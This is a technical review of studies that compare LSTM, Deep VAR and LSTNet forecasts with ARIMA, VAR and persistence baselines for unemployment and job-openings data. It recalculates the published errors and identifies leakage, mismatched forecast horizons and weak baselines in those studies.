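Suppose none of the 318 candidate indicators had any real connection with job openings, and a researcher ranked them by their correlation with openings over the 72 test months. A chance correlation over 72 months has a standard error of about 0.12, so the top 20 would all have correlations of at least 0.22, positive or negative, by luck alone. Economic series also have trends, and two unrelated series with trends can easily have a correlation of 0.8. A model given the top-ranked indicators will look good on those 72 months and lose the advantage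 afterwards. Only the LSTM could benefit from this selection, because ARIMA used no indicators.

To avoid the leak, a researcher has to repeat the filling, ranking and scaling at every forecast date, using only the data available then. The LSTNet study of US industries has a related problem with interpolated data.

### One-step forecasts against one long path

Kim does not state a forecast horizon, but the ARIMA model almost certainly made all 72 forecasts from the end of 2014 without seeing another observation, while the LSTM received new indicator data throughout. Job openings usually change by a few percent from month to month, so an ARIMA model that saw each new figure before forecasting the next could hardly miss by 24% on average. Kim also remarks that the ARIMA forecasts fail to follow the ups and downs of the series, whereas one-month-ahead forecasts would follow them a month late.

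Such a comparison favours the LSTM even if it has learned nothing. Take a series that follows a random walk with a typical surprise of σ per month. Persistence is then the best possible forecast. One month ahead its RMSE is σ, and k months ahead it is σ√k. If the forecaster makes one path of H months and never updates it, the expected squared error averaged over the path gives an RMSE of

σ√((H + 1) / 2)

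With H = 72, that is about 6σ. A researcher who scored persistence both ways would find an 83% lower error for the updated version, although both are the same model.

Maingo and Marevhula (2026) print every forecast in *Forecasting the South African Unemployment Rate*, so their comparison of an LSTM with a linear model can be checked. They used 71 quarterly rates from 2008 to the third quarter of 2025 and trained on the first 56. Their linear model was an ARIMAX, which is an ARIMA with outside indicators, here the number of people outside the labour force and the number of discouraged job-seekers. Their LSTM read the previous eight quarterly rates. They report an RMSE of 4.82 points for the ARIMAX and, for the LSTM, 0.82 in one table and 1.18 in another. The Diebold–Mariano statistic is 7.47, far beyond the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

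The 95% intervals around the ARIMAX forecasts widen from 2.24 points on either side for the first forecast to 3.17 for the second and 3.88 for the third. These widths are in the ratio 1 : √2 : √3, as theory predicts for a single forecast path from the end of 2021. The LSTM's intervals stay at 1.8 points on either side, and its training examples pair eight observed rates with the next one, so it almost certainly forecast one quarter ahead each time, from true rates.

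The official unemployment rate was 35.3% in the last quarter of 2021. In the next fifteen quarters it was 34.5, 33.9, 32.9, 32.7, 32.9, 32.6, 31.9, 32.1, 32.9, 33.5, 32.1, 31.9, 32.9, 33.2 and 31.9%. These rates reproduce the published errors of both models to within rounding, but only if each forecast is compared with the rate one quarter after its label. The table below therefore scores all forecasts on the fourteen quarters from the second quarter of 2022. The RMSEs for persistence are new calculations from the official rates.

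| Forecast | Latest rate it used | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | End of 2021, for all quarters | 4.82 |
| Persistence | End of 2021, for all quarters | 2.70 |
| LSTM | Previous quarter | 0.82 |
| Persistence | Previous quarter | 0.75 |

Persistence is also the simplest ARIMA model, an ARIMA(0,1,0). Updating it every quarter cuts its error by 72%. A Diebold–Mariano test comparing persistence with and without updates gives a statistic of about 8, using the same one-step setting as Maingo and Marevhula. The updated forecasts are therefore significantly better by that test, even though the model is the same.

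The LSTM's lead disappears against the updated version, and its RMSE is about 10% higher than that of persistence. Fourteen quarters are too few to tell a gap of that size from chance, so the two are best treated as about equal. The LSTM forecasts all lie between 31.9% and 33.2%, which looks accurate in a period when the actual rate barely moved. The network had little chance to learn more than that, because its first layer alone has 40,800 weights, while 56 quarters with a window of eight give at most 48 training examples. Validation error was lowest after only three passes through them.

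The ARIMAX did worse than a flat line for a different reason. South Africa's unemployment rate fell from 30.1% to 23.3% in the second quarter of 2020, because the lockdown stopped people from looking for work, and rebounded to 30.8% in the third. The model-selection program chose a seasonal term that adds 0.51 times the forecast error from eight quarters earlier. Eight quarters after the rebound, the ARIMAX forecast jumps by 2.9 points, from 33.8% to 36.7%. A forecast error of 5.6 points in 2020 would be enough to cause that. The forecast then stays at the higher level because the model predicts changes in the rate. A forecaster would normally tell the model to ignore the lockdown quarters, so the error is a failure of this specification more than of linear models in general.

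Maingo and Marevhula's paper has other problems. Three of the LSTM forecasts agree to the third decimal place with the forecasts for seven quarters later, which is hard to explain for a network that reads eight different past rates each time. An ARIMAX needs future values of its indicators to forecast fourteen quarters ahead, and the paper does not explain where these came from. If they were the actual values, the ARIMAX had information that no forecaster would have had.

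### Youth unemployment

In *Comparative Analysis of Time Series Models for Forecasting the U.S. Unemployment Rate* (2025), Li forecast the US unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24, using monthly data from December 1978 to July 2023. The LSTM had an RMSE of 1.03 and the ARIMA 3.52. Li does not state the forecast horizon or the length of the test period, and reports no significance test. The method section defines the MASE, which would have compared both models with a naive forecast, but Li reports only the RMSE.

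The ARIMA was a weak baseline. Youth unemployment rises every summer when students look for work, and Li's charts show a strong correlation every twelve months. Li notes that taking month-to-month changes did not remove this pattern. Li nevertheless chose an ARIMA(3,1,2), which has no seasonal terms, when a seasonal ARIMA was the obvious choice.

Li's figures allow a rough check on the ARIMA's one-month-ahead errors. Its Akaike score of −1178 implies a typical miss of 0.05 to 0.08 on the data used to fit it, in whatever unit Li used. If Li took the logarithm of the rate, as is common, this is a miss of 5% to 8%, which would be 0.6 to 1.0 points at a youth unemployment rate of 12%, no worse than the LSTM. The unit is a guess, and errors are usually larger on new data. Still, a jump from there to 3.52 points is easier to understand if the ARIMA predicted many months in a single run instead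 of one month ahead at a time.

Li observed that the LSTM's forecasts lag behind the actual rate and attributed this to the network's emphasis on long-term patterns. A simpler explanation is that the network had learned something close to persistence. Li also normalised the data before splitting them, so the scaling probably used the highest and lowest rates of the test period.

### Four countries without a linear model

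In *Unemployment rate forecasting*, Yurtsever (2023) proposes a hybrid model that stacks LSTM and GRU layers and tests it on monthly rates for the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Italy from January 1983 to May 2022. The hybrid beat a plain LSTM and a plain GRU in every country except Italy, where the GRU did best. All three models are recurrent networks, so the comparison doesn't show whether any of them is better than ARIMA. Maingo and Marevhula nevertheless cite Yurtsever, along with Li, as evidence that LSTM and hybrid models consistently beat traditional linear ones.

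### Central Europe

Madaras (2024), in *Deep Learning Algorithm Forecasting the Unemployment Rates in the Central European Countries*, compared ARIMA with a convolutional network, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (a simple feedforward network), but did not test an LSTM. The perceptron had 100 hidden units and took the last three monthly rates as input. Madaras used 152 months of data for each of five countries and held back the last ten, from November 2021 to August 2022. ARIMA was less accurate than at least one other method in every country, and the perceptron was the most accurate in four.

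The ARIMA errors are suspiciously large. In Czechia, ARIMA missed by 4.0 percentage points on average, although the unemployment rate averaged only 4.5% over the whole period. Dividing a model's mean absolute error by its MAPE gives a rough average of the actual rates over the forecast period, so the result should be nearly the same for all models of a given country.

| Country | ARIMA: mean absolute error | ARIMA: implied actual rate | Perceptron: mean absolute error | Perceptron: implied actual rate |
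|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 4.01 | 6.3% | 0.31 | 2.4% |
| Hungary | 2.72 | 6.3% | 0.21 | 3.3% |
| Poland | 3.60 | 6.3% | 0.47 | 2.6% |
| Romania | 0.86 | 6.3% | 0.28 | 5.9% |
| Slovakia | 0.09 | 6.2% | 0.18 | 6.1% |

For ARIMA, the convolutional network and the random forest, the implied unemployment rate is about the same in all five countries and matches Slovakia's. Madaras seems to have scored these three models against Slovak unemployment for all five countries, and only the perceptron against each country's own rate.

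If so, the true ARIMA errors were small. The Czech forecasts must have averaged about 6.3 − 4.0 = 2.3%, compared with an actual rate of about 2.4%. In Hungary and Poland, the ARIMA forecasts also averaged within about 0.2 points of the actual rate. Similar averages don't guarantee small monthly errors, but they rule out misses of three or four points.

Only the Slovak results are free of this problem. In them, ARIMA's mean absolute error was half the perceptron's. The random forest came first, ahead of ARIMA by 0.002 points, a fiftieth of the smallest change the official rate can show. Ten months is too short a period to tell these two methods apart, and Madaras ran no persistence forecast or significance test.

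### The claim of an 84–87% reduction

Siami Namin and Siami Namin (2018), in *Forecasting Economic and Financial Time Series*, reported that LSTM's error was on average 84% to 87% lower than ARIMA's, the boldest figure in this literature. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it set expectations for the field. It used stock indices, consumer prices, the dollar's exchange rate and the money supply, but no labour-market series. Each series was split only once, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

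An 85% reduction in error is too large to be a real gain in forecasting. A stock index is close to a random walk, so a good ARIMA forecast for next month is about as accurate as a forecast of no change. Cutting that error by 85% means cutting the squared error by 98%. A network that did this would predict almost all of the monthly movement in the stock market, and trading on its forecasts could be extremely profitable.

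Siami Namin and Siami Namin describe a rolling test in which both models forecast one month ahead. If they ran it that way, the horizon can't explain the gap. But, perhaps by coincidence, a persistence forecast, which repeats the last value, shows a similar advantage of 84% to 87% when it is updated every month and compared with a single persistence forecast covering roughly 80 to 120 months. Several of their test periods are that long. They also found that the number of training passes had no effect on accuracy and that the results varied at random, which would make sense if the network did little more than repeat the last value. The data section also has an apparent error, since the paper is dated 15 March 2018 but its stock data supposedly run to August 2018.

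In the same month, Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published a test on 1,045 monthly series in which simple statistical methods, including ARIMA, beat an LSTM and other machine-learning methods. Cook and Smalter Hall had already found that a plain LSTM forecast US unemployment less accurately than a linear autoregression at nine and twelve months ahead.

### A fairer test on unemployment and employment

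*Forecasting employment and unemployment in US. A comparison between models* (Lopes Muniz, 2020), a master's thesis from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro, has the best design in this group. It covers both the US unemployment rate and payroll employment, using 715 months of FRED-MD data from January 1960 to July 2019.

Lopes Muniz used rolling-origin evaluation, fitting each model on a moving 40-year window. This produced 234 forecasts one month ahead and 211 forecasts 24 months ahead, starting in 2000. Every model made a separate forecast for each horizon, so no model forecast a single long path while another received updates. The benchmark was an autoregression with three lags, plus the current unemployment rate in the unemployment equation.

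The LSTM had only four units. It could use all the FRED-MD series, as could adaptive Lasso (a linear model), a random forest, and a combination that fits the benchmark autoregression and then uses a random forest to predict its errors. The table gives each model's RMSFE divided by the autoregression's, calculated from the squared errors that Lopes Muniz reports.

| Series and model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
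|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unemployment** | | | | | |
| LSTM | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| Adaptive Lasso | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.06 |
| Random forest | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Autoregression plus forest | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| **Employment** | | | | | |
| LSTM | 1.67 | 1.78 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive Lasso | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
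| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Autoregression plus forest | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The LSTM was less accurate than the autoregression at every horizon up to a year. For unemployment, the autoregression was significantly better at one, three and six months (Diebold–Mariano p = 0.011, 0.011 and 0.045). For employment, the LSTM's error was 56% to 78% higher at horizons of up to six months (p < 0.001 at one month, p = 0.033 at three and p = 0.053 at six).

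The order reverses at 24 months, where the LSTM's RMSE is 12% lower than the autoregression's for unemployment and 21% lower for employment. Neither gain is significant at the 5% level, though the employment gain comes close (p = 0.051, against 0.242 for unemployment).

This is the only result in the group that could show a real advantage of the LSTM over a linear model, and the evidence is weak. The 211 forecasts look two years ahead and overlap, so they cover only about nine separate two-year spans. For employment, adaptive Lasso did almost as well with the same inputs, at 0.80 against the LSTM's 0.79, so most of the gain seems to come from the extra data and little from nonlinearity. For unemployment, the LSTM had the lowest squared error of all the models, but the random forest had a lower mean absolute error. The LSTM probably did better by avoiding a few very large errors, perhaps around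 the 2008 recession.

Lopes Muniz does not treat the LSTM's poor results as final. The thesis tested only one design, and networks are sensitive to their settings, so a larger or more complex one might do better. The results for every model are also limited because the data come from a single revised vintage and end before the pandemic.

### Which wins remain

The table sets each reported win against what is left of it after these corrections.

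| Study | Series and test period | Reported result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | US job openings, 72 months | LSTM's RMSE 53% below ARIMA's | No clear win. Holt-Winters has a lower MAPE, and the LSTM had extra inputs and probably fresher data |
| Maingo and Marevhula | South African unemployment, 14 quarters | LSTM's RMSE 75% to 83% below ARIMAX's | None. Updated persistence does as well |
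| Li | US youth unemployment, length not stated | LSTM's RMSE 71% below ARIMA's | Unproven. The ARIMA had no seasonal terms, and the horizon is unknown |
| Yurtsever | Unemployment in four countries | Hybrid beats LSTM and GRU in three | No evidence about ARIMA |
| Madaras | Unemployment in five countries, 10 months | Perceptron beats ARIMA in four | None. In the one sound comparison, ARIMA beats the perceptron |
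| Siami Namin and Siami Namin | Stock indices, prices, money, the dollar | LSTM's error 84% to 87% below ARIMA's | None for the labour market, and the size is implausible |
| Lopes Muniz | US unemployment and employment, 211 to 234 months | LSTM worse up to 12 months, better at 24 | A possible gain two years ahead, which a linear model matches for employment |

Most of these studies lack the comparison needed to show that an LSTM can beat ARIMA, but none proves that it can't. Cook and Smalter Hall's encoder-decoder still has the strongest result for a recurrent network on US unemployment.

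### A test that would settle the matter

A convincing test would need five models for each series: a persistence forecast, a linear model and an LSTM that use only the series' own past, and a linear model and an LSTM that use the same set of indicators. Comparing the two models within each pair would show what the network adds, and comparing the pairs would show what the indicators add. Kim's design compared a linear model without indicators to an LSTM with them, so it could not separate the two effects.

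All five models should forecast from the same dates and over the same horizons, such as one, three, six and twelve months. At each date, the researcher should use only the data vintage available that day, including when choosing lags, filling gaps, selecting indicators and scaling the data. For series without seasonal adjustment, the linear model needs seasonal terms. The researcher should train the LSTM at least 30 times at each date, average the forecasts, and report how much the individual runs differ.

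Showing that an LSTM forecasts better than an ARIMA takes a long test period. Suppose the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible if both rely mostly on the last observed rate. The improvement in RMSE must then be about 26% to be significant in a Diebold–Mariano test with 14 forecasts, and about 32% with ten. With 320 monthly forecasts, roughly 2000 to the end of 2026, an improvement of 5% is enough. For the shorter job openings series, ten years of initial training would leave about 190 forecasts, and the threshold would be about 6%. These figures are for forecasts one month ahead. At longer horizons the forecasts overlap, and the improvement must be larger.

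The researcher should also report the scores with and without 2020, since a few months that spring could decide the ranking on their own. With 320 dates, four horizons and 30 runs, one LSTM design requires training about 38,000 small networks per series. At ten seconds each, that takes a manageable four or five days on a single machine.

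## Do Deep VAR and LSTNet beat linear models on several series together?

Kim's LSTM used twenty indicators and the ARIMA model it beat used none, so that comparison could not show whether a network uses related series better than a linear model does. A VAR is the natural linear model for that test. A network could forecast better than a VAR from the same data if the series interact differently in different conditions. For example, a fall in job openings from a very high level may lead to few job losses, while the same fall from a low level leads to many. A VAR gives both falls the same effect, but a network can in principle learn the difference.

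### Deep VAR

The most direct way to turn a VAR into a network comes from a master's project at the Barcelona School of Economics, by Agustí, Altmeyer and Vidal-Quadras Costa (2021), in *Deep Vector Autoregression for Macroeconomic Data*. Their Deep VAR keeps one equation per series and the same lagged values on the right-hand side, but replaces each linear equation with an LSTM:

yᵢ(t) = fᵢ(y(t−1), …, y(t−p)) + eᵢ(t)

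Here y(t) contains the values of all the series in month t, and fᵢ is the LSTM that forecasts series i. Each series has its own network, so the unemployment and inflation forecasts use the same inputs but separate weights.

The Deep VAR paper compares the model only with an ordinary VAR, using monthly US data from 1959 to 2021 on output, inflation, interest rates and unemployment. Deep VAR had a much lower cumulative squared error for every series, with the largest gains in downturns. The paper concludes that Deep VAR captures the nonlinear behaviour of recessions.

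The cumulative errors cover the whole period, including the months the network trained on. A few recession months dominate the total, and a flexible model can fit those months closely after training on them. The cumulative errors are therefore weak evidence that the network would have forecast the next recession.

Deep VAR also benefited from very long lag lengths, at which the ordinary VAR overfitted. With four series and 24 lags, each VAR equation has 97 coefficients, and estimating them on about 720 months of data raises the expected squared error by roughly 16%. With six lags, the increase would be only about 4%. A fair comparison therefore has to let each model use the lag length that suits it.

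In an undated notice on the project's code page, Altmeyer and colleagues have since reported that a bug produced wrong test-set results in the paper's main table, and that the exercise suffered from look-ahead bias (leakage). They switched to a rolling-window test, tried the method on another dataset, and are no longer convinced that the paper's results are robust. The published test-set errors are therefore not reliable evidence about forecasting unemployment. The 2021 abstract still circulates, and Agustí and colleagues (2023) published the work as a chapter in a Bank for International Settlements volume on data science in central banking.

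*Deep VARs*, the guide to the project's software, does report unemployment errors for a smaller example that uses four Canadian series: employment, productivity, real wages and unemployment. They appear to be a standard teaching dataset of 84 quarters from 1980 to 2000. The guide forecasts quarterly changes, so the errors below should be in percentage points.

| Unemployment | Deep VAR | VAR |
|---|---|---|
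| RMSE one quarter ahead, training data | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| RMSE one quarter ahead, test data | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| RMSE of a single path over the test period | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Correlation of that path with the outcome | −0.31 | 0.39 |

Deep VAR's test error is 79% lower than the VAR's, but the VAR overfits badly. Its error is eleven times as large on the test data as on the training data. The program could choose up to twelve lags, which would give each equation 49 coefficients. If the VAR was trained on 80% of the quarters, about 55 observations remained after the lags, and in theory its test error would be about nine times its training error. That is close to the actual ratio, so each equation evidently had almost as many coefficients as observations.

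The correlations are more telling. The mean squared error of a forecast f is

(average error)² + var(f) + var(y) − 2 cov(f, y)

If the forecast and the outcome y are negatively correlated, the last term adds to the error, and the total exceeds var(y), the error of a flat line at the average outcome. Deep VAR therefore did worse than that flat line. The VAR's forecasts were positively correlated with the outcome but far too large. Scaling them down by the right amount would have brought their error below both the flat line's and Deep VAR's. Nobody knows the right amount in advance, but shrinkage in a Bayesian VAR is meant to reduce oversized forecasts, and neither Deep VAR comparison includes a Bayesian VAR.

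### A linear VAR with a learned trend

Li and Yuan (2022) gave the network a smaller job. Their DeepVARwT keeps the linear VAR but applies it to each series' deviation from a trend:

y(t) − μ(t) = A₁(y(t−1) − μ(t−1)) + A₂(y(t−2) − μ(t−2)) + e(t)

An LSTM produces the trend μ(t) only from functions of the date, such as t, t² and t³. Training estimates the trend and the A coefficients together and keeps the coefficients within the range where shocks die out. The series still affect each other linearly, so this model can't learn that a fall in vacancies matters more at some times than at others.

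They tested it on quarterly US data for the GDP gap (how far output is from its potential), inflation and the federal funds rate, making forecasts one to eight quarters ahead from 20 consecutive dates. They compared it with a VAR with a cubic trend, DeepAR, and DeepState, another recurrent network. In the table, the interval score rewards narrow forecast ranges that contain the outcome, and lower is better on both measures.

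| Average over eight quarters | VAR with trend | DeepAR | DeepVARwT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP gap, percentage error | 395% | 215% | 184% |
| Inflation, percentage error | 62% | 45% | 43% |
| Federal funds rate, percentage error | 43% | 64% | 37% |
| GDP gap, interval score | 4.1 | 30.6 | 6.3 |
| Inflation, interval score | 5.1 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Federal funds rate, interval score | 4.4 | 29.5 | 5.0 |

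DeepVARwT had the lowest percentage error for all three series, and the linear VAR had the best intervals for all three. The percentage errors for the GDP gap are large because the gap is often close to zero. The linear model's cubic trend was also weak, because a cubic curve fitted to forty years of data can bend sharply beyond that period. Economists would more often difference the series or use a Bayesian VAR. DeepAR had only three series to learn from, so its poor intervals don't show whether pooling helps. The study had no labour-market series and only 20 overlapping forecasts, so it supports at most the claim that a learned trend can beat a cubic one.

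### Six US series, before and after 2020

The best evidence for a multivariate network on unemployment comes from *Shock Propagation in LSTM Multivariate Time Series Systems* (Chan-Lau and Quach, 2025), a paper from the ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office. Chan-Lau and Quach trained an LSTM and a VAR on the same six quarterly US series: unemployment, wages, GDP, consumer prices, import prices and the money supply. Both models used eight lags and forecast one quarter ahead. The LSTM had 84 units, a number Chan-Lau and Quach chose after scoring a hundred trial configurations on data up to 2015.

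The LSTM beat the VAR on five of the six series before the pandemic and on all six afterwards. For unemployment, its RMSE was 41% lower in the first period and 60% lower in the second.

Chan-Lau and Quach did not run a persistence forecast, but one can be calculated from the official unemployment rates. They measured each series by its growth over the previous year, divided by a standard deviation, so a persistence forecast of the rate has to be converted to growth. In the second quarter of 2021, for example, it would have carried forward the latest rate, 6.2%. The rate a year earlier was 13.0%, so the forecast would have been a fall of 52%. The rate actually fell 55%, to 5.9%.

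The standard deviation of this growth rate is about 17% over 1985 to 2015 and about 30% over 1985 to 2024. The study must have scaled the data by something close to 30%. With 17%, failing to predict the jump in the second quarter of 2020 would alone have produced an RMSE of 3.4 for 2020 to 2024, more than the LSTM's 2.14. The scale was therefore calculated from data that include the test period, which is a mild form of leakage. The published averages also fit a first test period that starts in 2016, although the study labels it 2015–19.

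| Unemployment, one quarter ahead | RMSE, 2016–19 | RMSE, 2020–24 | MAE, 2016–19 | MAE, 2020–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.092 | 2.14 | 0.081 | 0.98 |
| VAR | 0.155 | 5.37 | 0.115 | 3.29 |
| Persistence (new calculation) | about 0.10 | about 2.1 | about 0.07 | about 0.8 |

The LSTM roughly ties with persistence, doing slightly better on one measure in the calm years and slightly worse on the other three. It beats the VAR by a wide margin because the VAR did so badly. The VAR's errors were more than 50% larger than those of persistence in the calm years and about 2.5 times as large after 2020.

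The VAR had 49 coefficients per equation and about 116 training quarters. Error in estimating these coefficients would by itself raise the model's expected RMSE by about 32%. In 2020, the VAR also applied its fixed coefficients to an input more than eight standard deviations above its average. An LSTM limits the effect of such an input because each of its outputs lies between −1 and 1, so its forecast can't grow in proportion to the input. Stock and Watson's safety rule, which discards forecast changes larger than any in the past, would give a linear model some of the same protection.

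On six monthly series, by contrast, the VAR had the lower RMSE in nine of twelve comparisons, and before the pandemic its error for the federal funds rate was 62% lower than the LSTM's. Chan-Lau and Quach suggest that linear models handle the noise in monthly data better. A simpler explanation is that the monthly VAR had more data per coefficient, about four observations compared with fewer than two and a half for the quarterly VAR. The monthly data include no labour-market series, so these results are not direct evidence about unemployment or payrolls.

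### Forty quarters in Mongolia

*Explaining the Dynamics of Key Macroeconomic Indicators through Deep Learning State-Space Models* (Ariunsukh and Sodnomdavaa, 2026) reports that neural networks forecast Mongolia's economy better than ARIMA and VAR models. The data cover inflation, unemployment, GDP growth and the exchange rate over 40 quarters, from 2015 to 2024. To make up for the short sample, the paper adds penalties to the training loss for forecasts that conflict with economic theory. One penalty is based on Okun's law, under which unemployment tends to fall when output grows quickly, so the loss increases if a network forecasts a boom and rising unemployment together. The penalties resemble a Bayesian prior that pulls forecasts toward economic theory instead of toward persistence.

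It is a sensible idea for a short sample, but the paper gives no error figures for ARIMA or the VAR, so readers can't check the claim that the networks were more accurate. The closest comparison is with a regularised VAR. The paper reports only that the networks outperformed it, in a discussion of forecasts for 2025 that has no actual outcomes to compare them with.

The network's mean absolute error for unemployment, 1.23 percentage points, doesn't fit the claim either. The paper's headline percentage errors are 3.7% to 5.2%. An error of 1.23 points is 5.2% of an unemployment rate of about 24%, but the paper forecasts rates of 8% to 9% for 2025. In the eight quarters of data the paper prints, the rate moved by an average of 1.5 points between quarters, so repeating the previous quarter's rate might have done about as well.

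The paper also describes its test data in three different ways. In one place the test year is 2022 and the validation period is 2023 to 2024, in another the last twelve quarters are unseen test data, and in the results the models train on data up to 2023 and forecast the four quarters of 2024. The introduction calls the evidence exploratory, which is more accurate than the conclusion's claim that the results "confirm" the model's responsiveness to shocks.

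### How LSTNet works

LSTNet (Long- and Short-term Time-series Network) forecasts many series with one four-part network. Guokun Lai and colleagues published it in 2018.

The first is a convolutional layer, a set of filters that slide along the data. Each filter covers all the series over a few consecutive periods, multiplies every value by a weight and adds up the results. A negative total becomes zero. Suppose a filter covers two months of changes in job openings and weekly hours, with a weight of −1 on each. If openings fell by 3% and then 2%, and hours fell by 0.5% in both months, the output is 3 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6. If both series had risen by the same amounts, the total would be −6 and the output would be zero. This filter gives a positive output when both series fall and zero when both rise, which a single linear term can't do.

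The filter outputs go to a GRU. A second recurrent layer has skip connections, which link each period to one several steps earlier. With a skip of twelve in monthly data, last November's output feeds directly into this November's.

The fourth part is a plain autoregression on the series' own recent values, and the final forecast is the sum of the two:

forecast = network output + w₁y(t) + w₂y(t−1) + … + b

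The linear part handles changes in the scale of a series, which recurrent units adjust to poorly. If the network part contributes nothing, LSTNet is just an autoregression. Comparing the full model with the linear part alone would test whether the other three parts help.

### LSTNet on ten US industries

*Forecasting Labor Markets with LSTNet* applied the network to ten US industries, using each industry's employment, hours, earnings, unemployment, job openings, hires and separations from March 2006 to December 2024. The target was the change in employment over the next seven days, on a normalised scale. The table compares LSTNet's scores with those of the paper's persistence forecast. The LSTNet RMSEs are the square roots of the paper's reported mean squared errors.

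| Industry | LSTNet sMAPE | Persistence sMAPE | LSTNet RMSE | Persistence RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and health | 13% | 149% | 0.19 | 0.87 |
| Financial activities | 13% | 197% | 0.17 | 1.06 |
| Professional services | 17% | 161% | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Leisure and hospitality | 18% | 166% | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Construction | 21% | 170% | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Transport and utilities | 33% | 184% | 0.41 | 1.06 |
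| Other services | 34% | 177% | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Information | 41% | 140% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Manufacturing | 51% | 120% | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Natural resources | 53% | 198% | 0.43 | 1.06 |
| Average | 29.5% | 166% | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The paper reports an average sMAPE of 26.7%, but its industry figures average 29.5%. It describes the 26.7% in one place as the average across industries and in another as the score for the industries' averaged predictions, which would be a different quantity.

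The two measures also rank the industries differently by how hard they are to forecast. Manufacturing has an sMAPE of 51% but a fairly low RMSE, probably because its employment changes are often close to zero. Leisure and hospitality has an sMAPE of 18% but the second-highest RMSE, because it had a few enormous employment changes in 2020 and 2021.

Persistence is the only real baseline, because the other comparison is an "oracle" that averages the actual future values, which no forecaster could use. The paper discusses DeepAR, the Temporal Fusion Transformer and Deep VAR but tests none of them. It also runs no ARIMA model or VAR, so its results can't show that LSTNet beats a linear model.

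Even the persistence scores look wrong. Always forecasting the average change gives an RMSE of about 1 on standardised data, and always forecasting zero gives an sMAPE of 200%. The reported persistence scores are close to both figures in most industries. A forecast that repeated the last weekly change should do much better on these data because of how the study built them.

### How interpolation reveals next month's figure

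The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these industry series monthly, and the study uses weekly values interpolated from them. Each value interpolated between two monthly figures depends partly on the later one. Suppose an industry employed 8,200 thousand people in March, 8,240 thousand in April and 8,228 thousand in May. With four weeks to a month, linear interpolation gives the weekly figures below. The forecast assumes that the last weekly change repeats.

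| Week | Interpolated employment (thousands) | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (March figure) | 8,200 | | |
| 1 | 8,210 | | |
| 2 | 8,220 | 8,220 | 0 |
| 3 | 8,230 | 8,230 | 0 |
| 4 (April figure) | 8,240 | 8,240 | 0 |
| 5 | 8,237 | 8,250 | −13 |
| 6 | 8,234 | 8,234 | 0 |
| 7 | 8,231 | 8,231 | 0 |
| 8 (May figure) | 8,228 | 8,228 | 0 |

By week 1, anyone with the dataset can calculate the April figure as 8,200 + 4 × 10 = 8,240. A real forecaster would have to wait for the Bureau to publish it in early May. The rule is exactly right in three weeks out of four and misses only when a new month begins. It is linear, with weights of 2 on the latest value and −1 on the one before, so LSTNet's autoregressive part could learn it on its own.

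The effect on the scores can be large. A model with no forecasting skill could repeat the last weekly change within a month and forecast the average change when a new month starts. If monthly changes are unpredictable, its RMSE one week ahead would be √(1/4) = 0.5 on standardised data, half that of always forecasting the average. LSTNet's average RMSE is lower, at 0.33, but the study does not provide enough information to tell how much of the difference is due to forecasting skill.

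The test period is also unclear. The appendix settings reserve 20% of the data for testing. If those are the latest weeks, the test starts in 2021, but the paper discusses the model's errors in 2020 among its results. Either the test weeks came from throughout the sample, so the model was also trained on neighbouring weeks, or some of the scores cover training data. The text and the appendix also give different network sizes, with 64 recurrent units in one and 100 in the other.

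Using the monthly figures as published would avoid the interpolation problem and leave about 225 months per industry, or 2,250 observations across the ten. That is still enough to train a small network on all the industries together.

### What a fair multivariate test needs

The five-model design for testing an LSTM against ARIMA also works for several series together if a VAR replaces the linear model with indicators and a Deep VAR or LSTNet replaces the LSTM with indicators. None of the studies above ran all five models, so none measured whether a network gains more from related series than a VAR does.

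A fair comparison needs a good VAR. The unrestricted VARs in these studies had up to 49 coefficients per equation on quarterly data, and the two with reported unemployment errors forecast unemployment very badly. The standard remedy is a Bayesian VAR with the Minnesota prior. The researcher should choose its lag length and the strength of its prior as carefully as the network's size. Shrinkage may matter more than the choice between linear and nonlinear models. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) used a large set of economic and financial predictors to forecast the range of possible outcomes and found that shrinkage was essential, while nonlinearity improved accuracy only a little.

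The models also need the data as a forecaster would have had them, with different series ending in different months. In early December 2026, the latest payroll figure was for November and the latest job openings figure was for October. A test that runs both series through November gives the models an openings figure that nobody had yet. That would favour the multivariate models over ARIMA, and could favour whichever of them relies most on openings.

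Finally, the researcher should report unemployment and payroll errors separately from those of the other series, in percentage points and thousands of jobs. A network can have the lowest average error over six series because it forecasts import prices well, as the LSTM did after 2020, yet forecast unemployment no better than persistence.

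## What wins on economic series in general

Studies of unemployment and payrolls usually cover a few series and one or two recessions, too few to rank models reliably. Tests on hundreds or thousands of series reduce the effect of chance, although most of those series have nothing to do with jobs. Simple statistical methods led these large tests until about 2018. Networks trained on many series then caught up, and pretrained foundation models now lead the general benchmarks by a wide margin. That lead has not carried over to US economic data, where ARIMA had the lowest average error in the newest test.

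### The M competitions and the Monash archive

Spyros Makridakis has organised forecasting competitions, known as M, M2, M3 and so on, since the 1980s. The Theta method won M3 in 2000. It combines a straight trend line with exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values and gives older values less weight.

The 2018 test in which ARIMA beat an LSTM used monthly series from M3. Eight statistical methods beat the machine-learning methods at every horizon and on both accuracy measures. But Makridakis and colleagues trained each network on one series at a time, with no more than about 130 observations, so the test provides little evidence about global models, which are trained on many series at once.

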